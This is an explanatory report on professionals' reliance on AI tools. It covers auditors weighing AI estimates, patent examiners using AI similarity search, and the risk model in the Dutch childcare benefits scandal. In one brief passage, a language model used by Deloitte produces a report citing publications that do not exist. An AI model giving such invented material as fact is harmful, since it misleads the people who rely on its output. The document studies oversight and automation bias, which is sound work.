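The case was also simpler than a real audit, since the auditors didn't have to argue with the bank's finance director and no inspector would review their file. Few of them had used AI at work, so the experiment measured their reaction to something new. That reaction could become more favorable with use, or less favorable once auditors have seen the system make mistakes.

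### Why discounting favours the client

In this experiment, the AI system's estimate differed from the figure given by the client bank's management. Auditors who gave the AI estimate less weight relied more on management's figure, so distrusting the AI made them less sceptical of the bank, though they may have felt they were being careful.

The difference could determine whether the accounts contain a material misstatement. Suppose an error above $10 million is material for this bank and the audit firm's estimate is right. With a structured process, the average adjustment based on human evidence would leave $8.2 million uncorrected, below the limit, while the average adjustment based on AI evidence would leave $16.8 million, above it.

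If the audit firm's estimate were wrong, the smaller adjustment might be closer to the truth. The correct allowance can't be known, since the bank is fictional and even real estimates of this kind have no single right answer. However, the case gave auditors in all four groups a reason to doubt management, which had left out the index that produced the lowest values.

A client can also make its estimate look more objective without making it less biased. Monthly index data look precise, and an auditor can check that the bank copied them correctly. But management chooses the indices, and replacing one changes the value of every building. If auditors are easier to persuade with structured data when the opposing evidence comes from an AI system, a manager who wants a small allowance has a reason to present the estimate using such data.

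Automation bias could also favour the client. If an AI tool wrongly agrees with management's figure, an auditor who accepts the output has no reason to propose an adjustment. The same auditor might therefore be too sceptical of the tool when it contradicts the client and too trusting when it agrees. The experiment covered only cases where the tool contradicted the client.

Some of the discounting may come from auditors' expectations about the client. In the experiment by Commerford and colleagues, auditors thought management was less likely to accept an adjustment based mainly on AI evidence. This expectation did not explain the main result, and it may also be too pessimistic. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. The researchers varied whether the executives' company and the auditor each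 used AI or human specialists. Executives whose company used AI made larger adjustments when the auditor also used it. For executives whose company used human specialists, the source of the auditor's figure made no difference.

### A longer explanation

An auditor who receives only a short memo has little basis for judging it except who wrote it. Commerford and Holman reasoned that more detail would shift auditors' attention from the source to the evidence. They tested this with 98 working audit managers, who averaged about seven years' experience.

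The fictional client was a car and property insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's estimate was $588 million, again a difference of $28 million. The estimates differed because the two sides disagreed about how much people would travel after the pandemic, and less travel means fewer accidents. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level, while the audit firm expected it to stay 10% below.

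Some managers received a brief memo on the audit firm's methods and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast. As before, the evidence came either from human specialists or from an AI system.

With the brief memo, managers proposed an average adjustment of $12.8 million on AI evidence and $19.2 million on human evidence. With the longer memo, the averages were $16.7 million on AI evidence and $15.7 million on human evidence, a small difference that could be due to chance.

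Detail appeared to close the gap both by raising the weight auditors gave the AI estimate and by lowering the weight they gave the human one. If so, part of what looks like algorithm aversion is deference to human experts, which fades once auditors can see how much of the expert's figure is guesswork. A firm that used its auditors' reliance on human specialists as the target for their reliance on AI tools might then be setting that target too high.

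However, neither movement was statistically significant by itself. The overall pattern passed the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment by Commerford and colleagues also used one-sided tests, but its main pattern would narrowly pass a two-sided test.

The extra section made auditors treat identical evidence from two sources more equally, but that doesn't mean longer explanations improve judgment. A detailed account of a bad forecast might expose the flaw, or it might just look thorough. Testing this would require a memo with a flawed assumption, to see whether more auditors reject the estimate when the memo includes the extra section.

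### Algorithms that learn, and auditors who give them input

Some valuation systems apply fixed rules, while others revise them as new data arrive. Auditors could reasonably prefer either kind. A fixed system is easier to document, and a colleague who reruns it will get the same answer. A learning system may stay more accurate when the economy changes, but the version that produced an estimate in January may no longer exist when somebody reviews the file in June.

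Ulla and Commerford tested this preference with 100 working auditors with an average of about seven and a half years' experience. The fictional client was an oil and gas company whose patent on drilling technology had lost value because a competing technology was in development. The company had written the patent down by $13.2 million. The audit firm's software forecast slower sales growth, and its estimate implied a further loss of $10.5 million.

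All the auditors received the same estimate from the software. Some read that its algorithms could adapt and improve over time, and others read that they were fixed. The researchers also varied the uncertainty about natural gas prices, on which the patent's value depended. Each auditor saw four price forecasts, which followed similar, steady paths in one version and swung widely and diverged in the other. The average forecast for each year was the same in both versions.

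| Description of the software | Lower uncertainty | Higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | $5.7m | $6.6m |
| Fixed algorithm | $6.7m | $5.0m |

When prices were hard to predict, auditors proposed larger adjustments if they believed the software could learn. The evidence for this difference is weak, with a p-value of 0.06 on a one-sided test. When prices were easier to predict, the adjustments did not differ reliably between the two kinds of software. Every group had AI evidence, so the experiment can't show how these auditors would have treated evidence from a human specialist.

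A second experiment recruited 145 people with business degrees online to play the role of a company's accounting manager. They valued the patent, saw the software's estimate and could then revise their own figure, so the researchers could calculate weight on advice directly. Participants again gave more weight to the learning algorithm when uncertainty was high.

The software's estimate in that experiment was always 20% below the participant's own, so somebody who valued the patent at $50 million would see $40 million. This kept the percentage disagreement the same for everyone, which made groups easier to compare. But the advice added no information about the patent, so the extra weight participants gave the learning algorithm could not have been a response to better evidence.

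*The Accounting Review* later published the research. *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025), a summary of the research, quotes Ulla as saying that a firm's description of its system can significantly influence how users rely on it. This should worry firms as much as it encourages them, because training that stresses how well a tool adapts could increase reliance on it without making estimates more accurate.

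Giving auditors some control over the system is another way to influence their reliance on it. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examines how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. It relates this to perceived control and to locus of control, the extent to which people believe outcomes depend on their own actions.

An auditor's input can make an AI estimate less independent of management's, whether or not it changes how much the auditor relies on the tool. If the auditor enters a sales growth rate taken from management's forecast, the AI estimate will move towards management's figure, and the two may agree largely because they share an assumption. An auditor who counted that agreement as independent support would be overrelying on the tool.

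### Auditors' view of their own skills

Mark Peecher, Christian Pietsch, Sebastian Stirnkorb and Isaac Yamoah studied whether auditors' aversion to AI advice could come from how they see their own skills. Audit firms now put great emphasis on digital skills, which many experienced auditors consider their weak point. The researchers expected these auditors to protect their self-regard by finding fault with advice that relied on AI. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025), since published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, reports two experiments that support this idea.

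The participants were highly experienced working auditors in the Netherlands. *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports that the researchers visited audit firms and training events and had participants complete the task on paper, so that nothing on a screen could distract them.

The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about one of their strongest skills and others about one of their weakest. As far as they knew, the exercise was unrelated to the audit case that followed.

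In that case, management had proposed an aggressive discount rate for a fair value estimate. A discount rate converts future income into a value today, and a small change in the rate can change that value substantially. Income of $10 million in ten years is worth about $5.6 million today at a rate of 6%, but about $4.6 million at 8%. A valuation specialist told all of the auditors that management's rate was too aggressive, and the versions of the case they saw differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

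*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026) reports that auditors who had written about a weak skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had written about a strong skill did not show this discounting. The specialist was a person in every version, so the aversion extended to a human expert who used AI.

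The second experiment added a neutral group that wrote about their commute. Auditors who wrote about a strong skill gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. The researchers suggest that many auditors may already feel inadequate about their digital skills, even without an experimenter reminding them.

This study is also valuable because it comes from a different team. Benjamin Commerford co-wrote all the other experiments with auditors described so far, and those with reported adjustments used similar fictional cases. In this study, too, discounting the advice led auditors to accept an aggressive estimate from management.

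Peecher and colleagues recommend that firms remind auditors of their existing strengths when training them to use AI. This exercise improved decisions in the experiment because the specialist was right to object to management's rate. If the AI-based advice had been wrong, making auditors more receptive to it could have worsened their decisions. The auditors also did the exercise immediately before the case, so its effect might be weaker a month after a training day.

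### Whether auditors notice when the AI is wrong

None of these experiments gave working auditors a wrong AI estimate to catch, so they don't show how often auditors accept wrong estimates. An auditor who moves 40% of the way to an AI estimate might move just as far when the estimate contains an obvious mistake, or might reject it at once.

Kathryn Holmstrom and Christian Peters propose an experiment with working auditors and seeded errors in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, which has no results. They predict that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will feel less motivated and therefore do worse on the next task, even if they do that one without AI.

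The researchers plan two experiments, with about 120 auditors in each. Participants would either work through loan-loss estimates themselves or have a tool like ChatGPT do most of the work. The first experiment would then measure the motivation of junior auditors. In the second, more senior auditors, if the researchers can recruit them, would then judge another client's loan-loss allowance. That case contains signs that management was too optimistic. Some are easy to see, and others appear only when the auditor combines several pieces of information, such as returns on a type of property and developments in its location. The software would record how long participants spent on each piece.

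The seeded problems are in the client's estimate, not in the AI output. The experiment could therefore show whether using AI makes auditors less thorough afterwards, but not how often they accept an AI system's mistakes. An audit firm would need to know both, because a tool that is accurate on every loan it examines could still do harm if the auditor then reads the next file less carefully.

In a well-known failure in 2025, the audit firm Deloitte used a language model to help prepare a consulting report for the Australian government. The report cited publications that do not exist, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Looking up the references would have exposed the errors, so the case resembles a commission error in which an auditor accepts a wrong finding drafted by AI. But the report was not an audit, and one published failure doesn't show how often auditors accept invented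 material in the accounts they check.

Auditors are divided about the risk. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a survey in which some auditors stressed gains in quality and efficiency, while others worried about relying too much on AI. Their views varied with their position, their experience and how involved they were in their firm's digital projects. In a survey by the audit software company Caseware, which Peecher and colleagues cite, 88% of auditors said that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. These answers don't show how often auditors accept wrong estimates.

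Audit firms could learn more from their own files. But in 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. The regulator named automation bias in its March 2026 guidance.

Without such monitoring, a firm can't tell whether its auditors give AI estimates too little weight or too much. Reassuring auditors about their skills, or praising a tool's ability to learn, might help a team that dismisses good estimates but could do harm in a team that already accepts any estimate the tool gives.

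For each complex estimate, a firm could start by recording management's figure, the estimate from the AI or human specialist, and the final adjustment. Consistently smaller adjustments with AI evidence could be a sign of aversion to AI, although firms may use AI on different clients or easier estimates. The records would not show which estimates were right. For loan losses, some of that information arrives later, when borrowers repay or default. Even then, a large loss doesn't prove that the allowance was unreasonable, because an unforeseeable recession may have caused it.

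## Patent examiners and AI search and classification

An AI search tool's most damaging mistake for a patent examiner is usually to omit the document that would rule out the patent. The tool can make this mistake even when every document it lists is relevant.

### From application to decision

Suppose a company applies for a patent on a travel cup whose lid closes automatically when the cup tilts. The application ends with its claims, numbered sentences that define what the company would own. The main claim combines three elements: a cup, a lid, and a mechanism that closes the lid when the cup tilts.

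The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first assigns each patent application to one or more technology classes. The main class determines which art unit, a group of examiners who know a particular field, receives the application. An examiner reads the claims and searches databases of patents and other literature for prior art, mostly by keyword and technology class.

The examiner then decides whether the claim is new and whether it would have been obvious, given the prior art, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. A claim is not new if a single earlier document contains all of its elements. An old patent on a self-closing cup would therefore defeat the claim on its own. One on a cup with a hand-operated lid would not, but the examiner might combine it with a document on tilt-operated valves and argue that the combination was obvious. An examiner who rejects the application has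 to give reasons, and the applicant can revise or withdraw it.

AI can affect the search before the examiner begins. Rai (2019) notes in *Machine Learning at the Patent Office* that the USPTO had started to use machine learning for classification as well as search. If a tool classified a cup as a valve, the application could go to examiners who know valves, and they might never search the patents on cups.

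### How a similarity search ranks documents

A traditional Boolean search finds documents that contain the exact words the examiner enters. A search for "cup AND lid AND tilt" misses a patent on a "vessel" with a "closure". Similarity search is meant to avoid such misses by comparing whole texts. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique that Rai describes, treats words that often occur in the same documents as related in meaning. If "gene" and "encode" keep appearing together, the method can link them into a single concept.

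The software turns each document into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

To calculate the score, the tool multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The tool then lists the documents from highest score to lowest.

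An invention can have a high similarity score and still be new. Zheng (2025), in *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, calculated these scores for the claims of 638,159 US applications, using vectors of 50 numbers. For nine in ten applications, the closest earlier patent in the same technology class scored at least 0.93, yet examiners approved 68% of all applications. Examiners can use the scores to decide which patents to read first, but they still have to read them to judge whether an invention is new.

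A search's precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant documents that it retrieved. If a search retrieves 50 documents and 10 are relevant, its precision is 20%. If the databases hold 12 relevant documents altogether, its recall is 83%. An examiner can judge precision by reading the retrieved documents, but cannot judge recall without knowing about the two relevant documents the search missed.

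A list full of useful documents can make a search look complete when it isn't. If the decisive patent is ranked 400th and the examiner stops at the 50th result, the examiner makes an omission error. A different search may still reveal the error, but otherwise it usually lasts until a competitor has a reason to look for the missed patent.

### The same cup in two vocabularies

Applicants choose the wording of the text that the tool compares. Suppose the decisive earlier patent describes a coffee cup with a lid that shuts when the cup is tilted, and another describes an ordinary screw-top bottle. A very simple tool reduces each document to five key words, so the cosine similarity of two documents is the number of key words they share divided by five.

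The company could describe its invention in plain words (drink, cup, lid, shut, tilt) or in formal ones (beverage, vessel, closure, obstruct, tilt).

| Earlier patent and its key words | Score with plain wording | Score with formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Self-closing cup: coffee, cup, lid, shut, tilt | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Screw-top bottle: beverage, vessel, closure, screw, thread | 0 | 0.6 |

The invention is the same, but the formal wording puts the irrelevant bottle first. If the database holds 300 bottle patents with similar wording, the self-closing cup ranks below all of them.

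A modern tool would do better because it would have learned that "vessel" can mean "cup". It would do less well with a term the applicant invented, such as "anti-egress element", because few earlier documents use it. A cup designer would work out that the term means a spill-proof lid and search for that instead.

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, call this problem input incompleteness. The tool lacks some of the information it needs for its prediction, possibly because the applicant has behaved strategically. It then favors prior art with similar wording over the most relevant prior art.

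USPTO computer scientists, whom Rai quotes, complained that applicants intentionally create "abstract vocabulary" for the claimed invention. They were arguing against simple keyword search, but abstract vocabulary can also mislead a similarity tool. Some of the confusion is unintentional, because software developers often use several names for one concept. In a 2009 study, Rai and two colleagues found little overlap between the patents a keyword search identified as software and those one of the three had identified by reading patents closely.

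Drawings could sometimes show what the words leave out. A picture of the cup would show the self-closing lid, whatever the applicant called it. But *AI Use at the USPTO*, a newsletter from the law firm OBWB, notes that the USPTO's current text-based tool ignores the drawings.

### Business students and a prototype search tool

Choudhury and colleagues studied the problem in an experiment with business school students, not working examiners. Rai describes an earlier version of the research, which the team carried out in cooperation with the USPTO. The researchers randomly assigned students with and without a background in computer science to use either traditional Boolean search or Sigma, a prototype that the USPTO's computer scientists had built.

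Sigma picks out distinctive terms in an application and retrieves documents that contain them. Users can give more weight to the title, the abstract, the claims or the description. They can also see whether a result shares a technology class, an art unit or cited patents with the application. These controls could help a skilled user correct a poor ranking. But if the application has been put in the wrong class, irrelevant documents could look like good matches.

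Students with a background in computer science found prior art more efficiently with Sigma. Students without that background did better with Boolean search, although it returned more irrelevant documents. The researchers suggest that this second group was comparatively good at sifting through irrelevant results quickly. An average across all the students could have hidden the difference between the groups.

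The experiment also examined knowledge of the invention's field by giving some students a hint from an expert. Choudhury and colleagues concluded that finding the most relevant prior art required this knowledge when the application's text was incomplete. They distinguished it from "vintage-specific" skills, which suit a particular generation of technology. For example, a chemist may fully understand what an applicant is trying to patent but be bad at adjusting a new search tool.

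Working examiners know their fields better than business students do, so they might correct the tool more often. But the students received the missing knowledge in a hint, without having to notice that they needed it. An examiner looking at a plausible list has to suspect that something is missing before using their knowledge to search for it. The experiment supports the claim that expertise can correct the tool's bias, but it does not show how often examiners would make that effort.

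According to Zheng, Sigma's developers found that it reduced examiners' search effort. We can't tell from search time alone whether examiners reached the same documents sooner, which would be an improvement, or stopped before finding the decisive one, which would be a sign of automation bias.

### A model applied to past decisions

An AI system can also predict which applications deserve a patent. Zheng trained a model on 199,262 granted applications filed between 2001 and 2005. It predicted how many times later patents would cite each one in the four years after the grant, a common measure of patent quality. Zheng then applied the model to applications from 2010 to 2013. Examiners had approved about half of those with the lowest predicted quality.

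A rejected application never becomes a patent that others can cite, so it is hard to check whether the model could improve on these decisions. Zheng addressed this selective-labels problem by comparing lenient and strict examiners in the same art unit. The USPTO assigns applications within a unit roughly at random, so both groups should receive applications of similar quality.

Zheng illustrates the method with 2,000 applications, split evenly between lenient and strict examiners. The lenient examiners grant 700 patents and the strict ones 500. The model then removes the 200 lenient grants with the lowest predicted quality, leaving 500 in each group. The 1,000 remaining patents were all granted, so Zheng can count their citations. In the actual data, lenient examiners approved 77.6% of applications and strict ones 49.5%.

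| Average citations over four years | All patents | Patents with at least one citation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict examiners alone | 1.79 | 3.53 |
| Lenient examiners plus the quality model | 2.55 | 4.47 |
| Lenient examiners plus a model of past decisions | 2.24 | 4.15 |

Zheng reports a 42% gain from the quality model across all patents, and a 26% gain when patents without citations are excluded. The abstract gives the gain as "up to 26%", although this is the lower figure.

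Citation counts don't measure whether a patent meets the legal standards that examiners apply. A patent on something the public already had might attract many citations, and a valid patent on a modest improvement might attract none. The third row of the table partly addresses this objection. Zheng trained a second model to imitate examiners' earlier decisions, whatever their reasons, and used it to remove the lenient grants it rated most likely to deserve rejection. The result still beat the strict examiners. However, a model trained on old decisions can also learn the mistakes in them.

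Zheng calls a grant a "false acceptance" if the quality model would have rejected the application. Busier examiners and more experienced examiners had higher rates of false acceptance, and the more experienced ones also had lower rates of false rejection. Disagreement with the model doesn't prove that the examiner was wrong in a particular case. But falsely accepted patents were more likely to expire early, which suggests that the model's predictions reflected something about their value.

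None of this measures reliance, because no examiner saw a prediction. The simulation removes all 200 patents the model chose, as if examiners had agreed every time. Examiners might override half of those choices, and the result could be better or worse than in the simulation depending on whether they kept the good patents or the bad ones. They might also search less carefully after seeing the model's prediction, an effect that can't be measured from decisions they made without the model.

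Applicants might adapt too. The strongest predictor was the number of earlier patents that the application cited, which accounted for 28.6% of the model's predictive power. Zheng left out citations that examiners added, so applicants control this number and could raise it without improving their inventions.

### How much the office has to explain

When the USPTO asked companies for AI search tools in 2018, it warned, "Black box solutions will not be accepted." It wanted the tools to be transparent to the public as well as to the office. Rai argues that this demand went too far.

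Rai argues that when an examiner rejects the cup because an earlier patent shows the same mechanism, it is largely irrelevant how the examiner found that patent, because the applicant can read it and dispute the comparison. She therefore considers prior art search a much easier case than, for example, a secret risk score in a criminal trial. The stakes for the individual are also lower, and a human examiner explains the final decision.

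Rai makes an exception for documents from distant fields. US law allows an examiner to cite a document to reject an invention as obvious only if the document comes from the same field or is reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. If the tool finds a medical valve that works like the cup's lid, the applicant may object that no cup designer would have consulted it. The office might then have to explain why the two are conceptually similar, which would be easier with a simple model. Even so, Rai thinks a general account of the training data and decision rules would usually be enough, without publishing the source code.

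Full transparency also has drawbacks. Private companies may refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and applicants could use the details to manipulate the search. Rai recounts that a company called AI Patents won a USPTO contract in 2016 but did not get another, and that the company cited transparency as an obstacle. She would still let the USPTO and the courts fully inspect private tools, and she wants agencies to demand performance data and make it public.

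Rai describes machine search as often "self-validating (or self-invalidating)" because the parties can argue over the documents it finds. An applicant facing rejection has good reason to challenge a wrongly cited document, but this check fails when the search misses a document, because the examiner then grants the patent and the applicant is satisfied. Rai notes that, under current case law, a court challenge to AI-assisted examination is likely only after a rejection. Publishing performance data would therefore matter most for omission errors, provided the data included recall.

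Rai also warns that a tool trained on examiners' old searches may repeat their omissions, because examiners often searched under time pressure. She recommends adding to the training data cases in which the USPTO's appeal board or a court later found prior art that invalidated a patent. Even good training data can go out of date, because inventors combine fields that used to be separate.

### The tools examiners now use

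In the USPTO's early testing, a small group of examiners used an AI search feature called "More Like This" on about 700 applications while also doing their normal searches (USPTO, 2021). The feature started from an earlier patent that the examiner had chosen. Similarity Search, which examiners began using in September 2022, instead builds its query from the text of the application. The USPTO presents it as an addition to other search tools and lets examiners decide whether to use the results.

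Hanlon (2025), in *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP*, the office's manual for examiners, told them that they must now run Similarity Search, previously optional, on applications for plant patents and for utility patents, which cover most inventions. The requirement could reduce omissions if examiners add the tool to the search they would have done anyway, but could increase them if examiners treat the tool's list as the whole search. The USPTO records the use of the tool in each application's search history, so researchers could check whether examiners now run fewer searches of their own.

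Examiners used the patent office's search system almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025, an official said in Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025), but it is unclear whether this counts only AI searches. Jamie Holcombe, then the office's chief information officer, said that 30% of references result from Similarity Search, according to the National Law Review. Examiners might have found many of those references without the tool, and the figure doesn't cover documents that both they and the tool missed.

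Examiners have mixed views of automated search. In a 2015 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, 76% said that a search engine that automatically looked for concepts and synonyms would make their searches easier. They wanted such a tool but had not used one. The National Law Review reports that some examiners question the quality of what Similarity Search finds. Anonymous readers who described themselves as examiners called the tool poor in comments on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool* (2025). Nobody can tell how typical these readers are, but an examiner with a low opinion of a tool may still run it and search no further.

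For design patents, which protect how a product looks, examiners can now search with images using DesignVision, a tool described in IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025). Image search avoids the vocabulary problem for designs, but not for inventions like the cup's mechanism, which need a utility patent. The European Patent Office has its own search software, ANSERA, and also uses machine learning to help classify applications.

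In October 2025, the USPTO began a pilot that gave applicants AI search results before an examiner looked at their case. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025) explains that each applicant received a ranked list of up to ten documents. For example, an applicant who saw an old self-closing cup on the list could narrow the claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and recover some fees. If the list missed that cup, the applicant might go ahead with claims that were too broad.

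The office planned to accept at least 1,600 applications. By mid-April 2026 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). It extended the deadline to June, and the pilot has since closed. Applicants had to volunteer and pay a fee, so their applications may not be typical. In its notice, the USPTO (2025) said it aimed to learn how applicants respond, whether it could produce the lists on a larger scale, and what to do next, but it did not list measuring examiners' reliance as an aim.

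None of these figures comes from a test of whether examiners rely too much on the tools. The USPTO could run such a test with patents that its appeal board or a court cancelled because of a document the original examiner had missed. Other examiners would search the original applications, some with Similarity Search and some without, and the office would count how many in each group found that document. If examiners with the tool found it less often, the tool would be causing omission errors. The test would need many cases in which the tool ranks the document low, because an examiner's own search matters most in those cases.

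## Risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to choose childcare benefit applications for officials to check, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The officials did not see the model's risk scores, and much of the harm came from rules and investigations that did not depend on the model, so the scandal is weak evidence that officials trusted it too much.

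### The families who had to repay

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Its share ranges from about a third for families with high incomes to 96% for those with the lowest. The tax administration's benefits office pays the money in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to pay some of it back.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the office treated parents after the government toughened its approach to benefit fraud in 2011. Parents who had made a small mistake, or none, had to repay up to tens of thousands of euros at once. When they asked what they had done wrong, the office often did not answer. Some parents lost their homes or marriages. Families with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately.

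Nobody knows exactly how many families the office harmed. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least that amount, but the procedure was so complex that some faced a wait of years. Amnesty International also counted about 70,000 children among those compensated. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

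### One application, from score to decision

Suppose a single mother with Polish citizenship applied for childcare benefit in 2016. She had two children, a low income and a childminder on the other side of the city. The benefits office's computer system calculated a draft award from her details. Once a month, the risk classification model scored all the drafts before the office paid any money.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the state secretary for finance, describes the model's features. They included the applicant's income, age, number of children, lack of a partner, type of childcare and any benefit debts, as well as the distance between the applicant's home and the childminder and the number of people registered at the applicant's address. A small personal contribution to the childcare costs often raised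 the score considerably, because officials had found more errors in such applications.

Another feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The mother did not, so her score went up. The office had included it partly because a criminal group had recently committed fraud by registering Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collecting benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed that applicants without Dutch citizenship made more mistakes on the forms.

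The model learned how much weight to give each feature from thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It combined the features into a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. If a mother's application scored 0.85, it was among the most suspicious that month, but her nationality alone could not have produced that score.

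The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and found that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials for a manual check (*Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, July 2020). According to the benefits office, officials in principle checked every application above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. The number checked depended on how many staff were available, according to the finance ministry's letter.

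The official who received the mother's file could compare her details with other records, phone her, ask for documents by letter or invite her to the office. The official could then approve or change the award. According to Amnesty International, officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however minor the error.

The mother received nothing while she waited, sometimes for several months. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, parents who already received the benefit and had asked for more continued to receive the old amount during the check. Amnesty International, however, describes the consequence as a suspension of payments.

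### What the officials knew

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established from the tax administration's written statements that the official did not know which features had raised the mother's score. The finance ministry later said that officials did not know the score itself either, and that they tested each application against the legal requirements.

An official who doesn't know that a file scored 0.85 can't anchor on that number. The official might still have assumed that the system had picked the file for a good reason, and searched until something turned up. This would be a form of automation bias, but the working method is evidence only that it was possible.

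The office could have tested this by giving officials identical files and telling only some officials that the model had selected the files. If the officials who were told found more errors or imposed larger corrections, knowing about the selection would have influenced them. Counting the selected files that officials corrected would not be enough to show this influence, because a model that works well selects files with more errors.

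An official who saw that citizenship had contributed to the mother's score could have discounted it. Because the reasons were hidden, the official could check her documents but not why the model had selected her. Removing the score from the screen may therefore have kept it from influencing officials while leaving the bias in the selection unchanged.

These accounts of what officials saw come largely from the tax administration, whose statements were not always reliable. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' other nationalities and did not select applicants by nationality. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office acknowledged that this had not been correct or complete. But the ministry published more than 70 documents with its 2021 letter, many of them work instructions, so outsiders can check its account of how officials worked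 against some of the office's records.

The model also estimated the risk of any error in an application, deliberate or not, rather than only the risk of fraud. If the mother had forgotten a signature, the model flagged her application correctly, and an official who found the missing signature did not make a commission error. The false accusation came later, when someone treated her mistake as fraud.

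### Large debts from small errors

Suppose the mother's childcare cost €10,000 a year. The state would pay €9,600 and she would owe the childcare provider €400. If she paid only €300, a proportionate correction might cost her €100 or a little more, but under the rules as the benefits office applied them, she could lose the whole €9,600.

The rule hit poorer families harder because they had received more. A high-income family with the same childcare costs would have received about €3,330, so it would have had to repay less for the same mistake, and from a higher income.

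Under another rule, parents lost the right to repay in instalments if the office had labelled them fraudsters and wanted more than €3,000 back. In these cases, staff assumed intent or gross negligence without verifying it. Amnesty International, citing the parliamentary committee's findings, reports that the office used the threshold to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans. The rule would have worked the same way without the risk model.

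Officials also made ordinary mistakes. The office sometimes lost documents that parents had sent, or failed to register them properly, and then reduced a benefit the parents were entitled to. Such mistakes could also affect later scores, because the office trained the model on applications that officials had checked after the model selected them. If officials wrongly recorded an application as incorrect, the model could give similar parents higher risk scores. The office also trained the model on some randomly chosen applications, which could correct for the model's choice of files but not for officials' mistakes in judging them.

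### Fraud targets and investigations by nationality

The tax administration had to show that its data-driven fraud detection recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were accurate. An official in such an organisation has a reason to resolve a doubtful case against the parent even without a model. To an outside observer, that decision would look the same as deference to a risk score.

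The director of the benefits office told the data protection authority that the risk model was meant to catch errors before the office had paid out too much, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. The office used the model only for provisional awards. The finance ministry conceded that checks on these awards often led to large repayments anyway, because the office applied the law strictly.

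Other investigations began without the model. In 2013 the tax administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, a team that looked for people who organised benefit fraud, often through childcare agencies. Its staff and colleagues in the benefits office searched the records by nationality. They investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 of them, or about 2%.

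The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality was discriminatory both in the model and in the searches for organised fraud. The office had not shown that it was necessary in either case. The law makes the benefit depend on lawful residence, but the model had no feature for that, only one for whether an applicant was Dutch.

Many parents with two nationalities were among the victims. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so its citizenship feature did not raise these parents' scores, although other features, such as a low income, might have. The government's own audit service found, however, that staff had looked up applicants' nationalities, including second ones, for the fraud team's cases.

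Other official reviews also put much of the blame on how people enforced the rules. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. A committee advising the government concluded that the office had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement.

### Automation bias or harsh law

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) presents the scandal as an example of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. According to the paper, the model assigned higher risk scores to people from minorities, and officials who were also suspicious of minorities were unlikely to override those scores.

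Some officials were clearly prejudiced. Staff called a group of families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest", for example. But staff had picked out these families themselves, so the remark does not show how officials treated the model's selections. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc infer the officials' adherence from the outcome, without figures on how often officials cleared a selected parent. The same outcome could result from an official who was prejudiced, one who trusted the system, or one who found a real error and applied a harsh rule to it.

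Amnesty International's 2021 press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to racial profiling in the model. The full report is more cautious. It calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not claim that all the harm came from discrimination.

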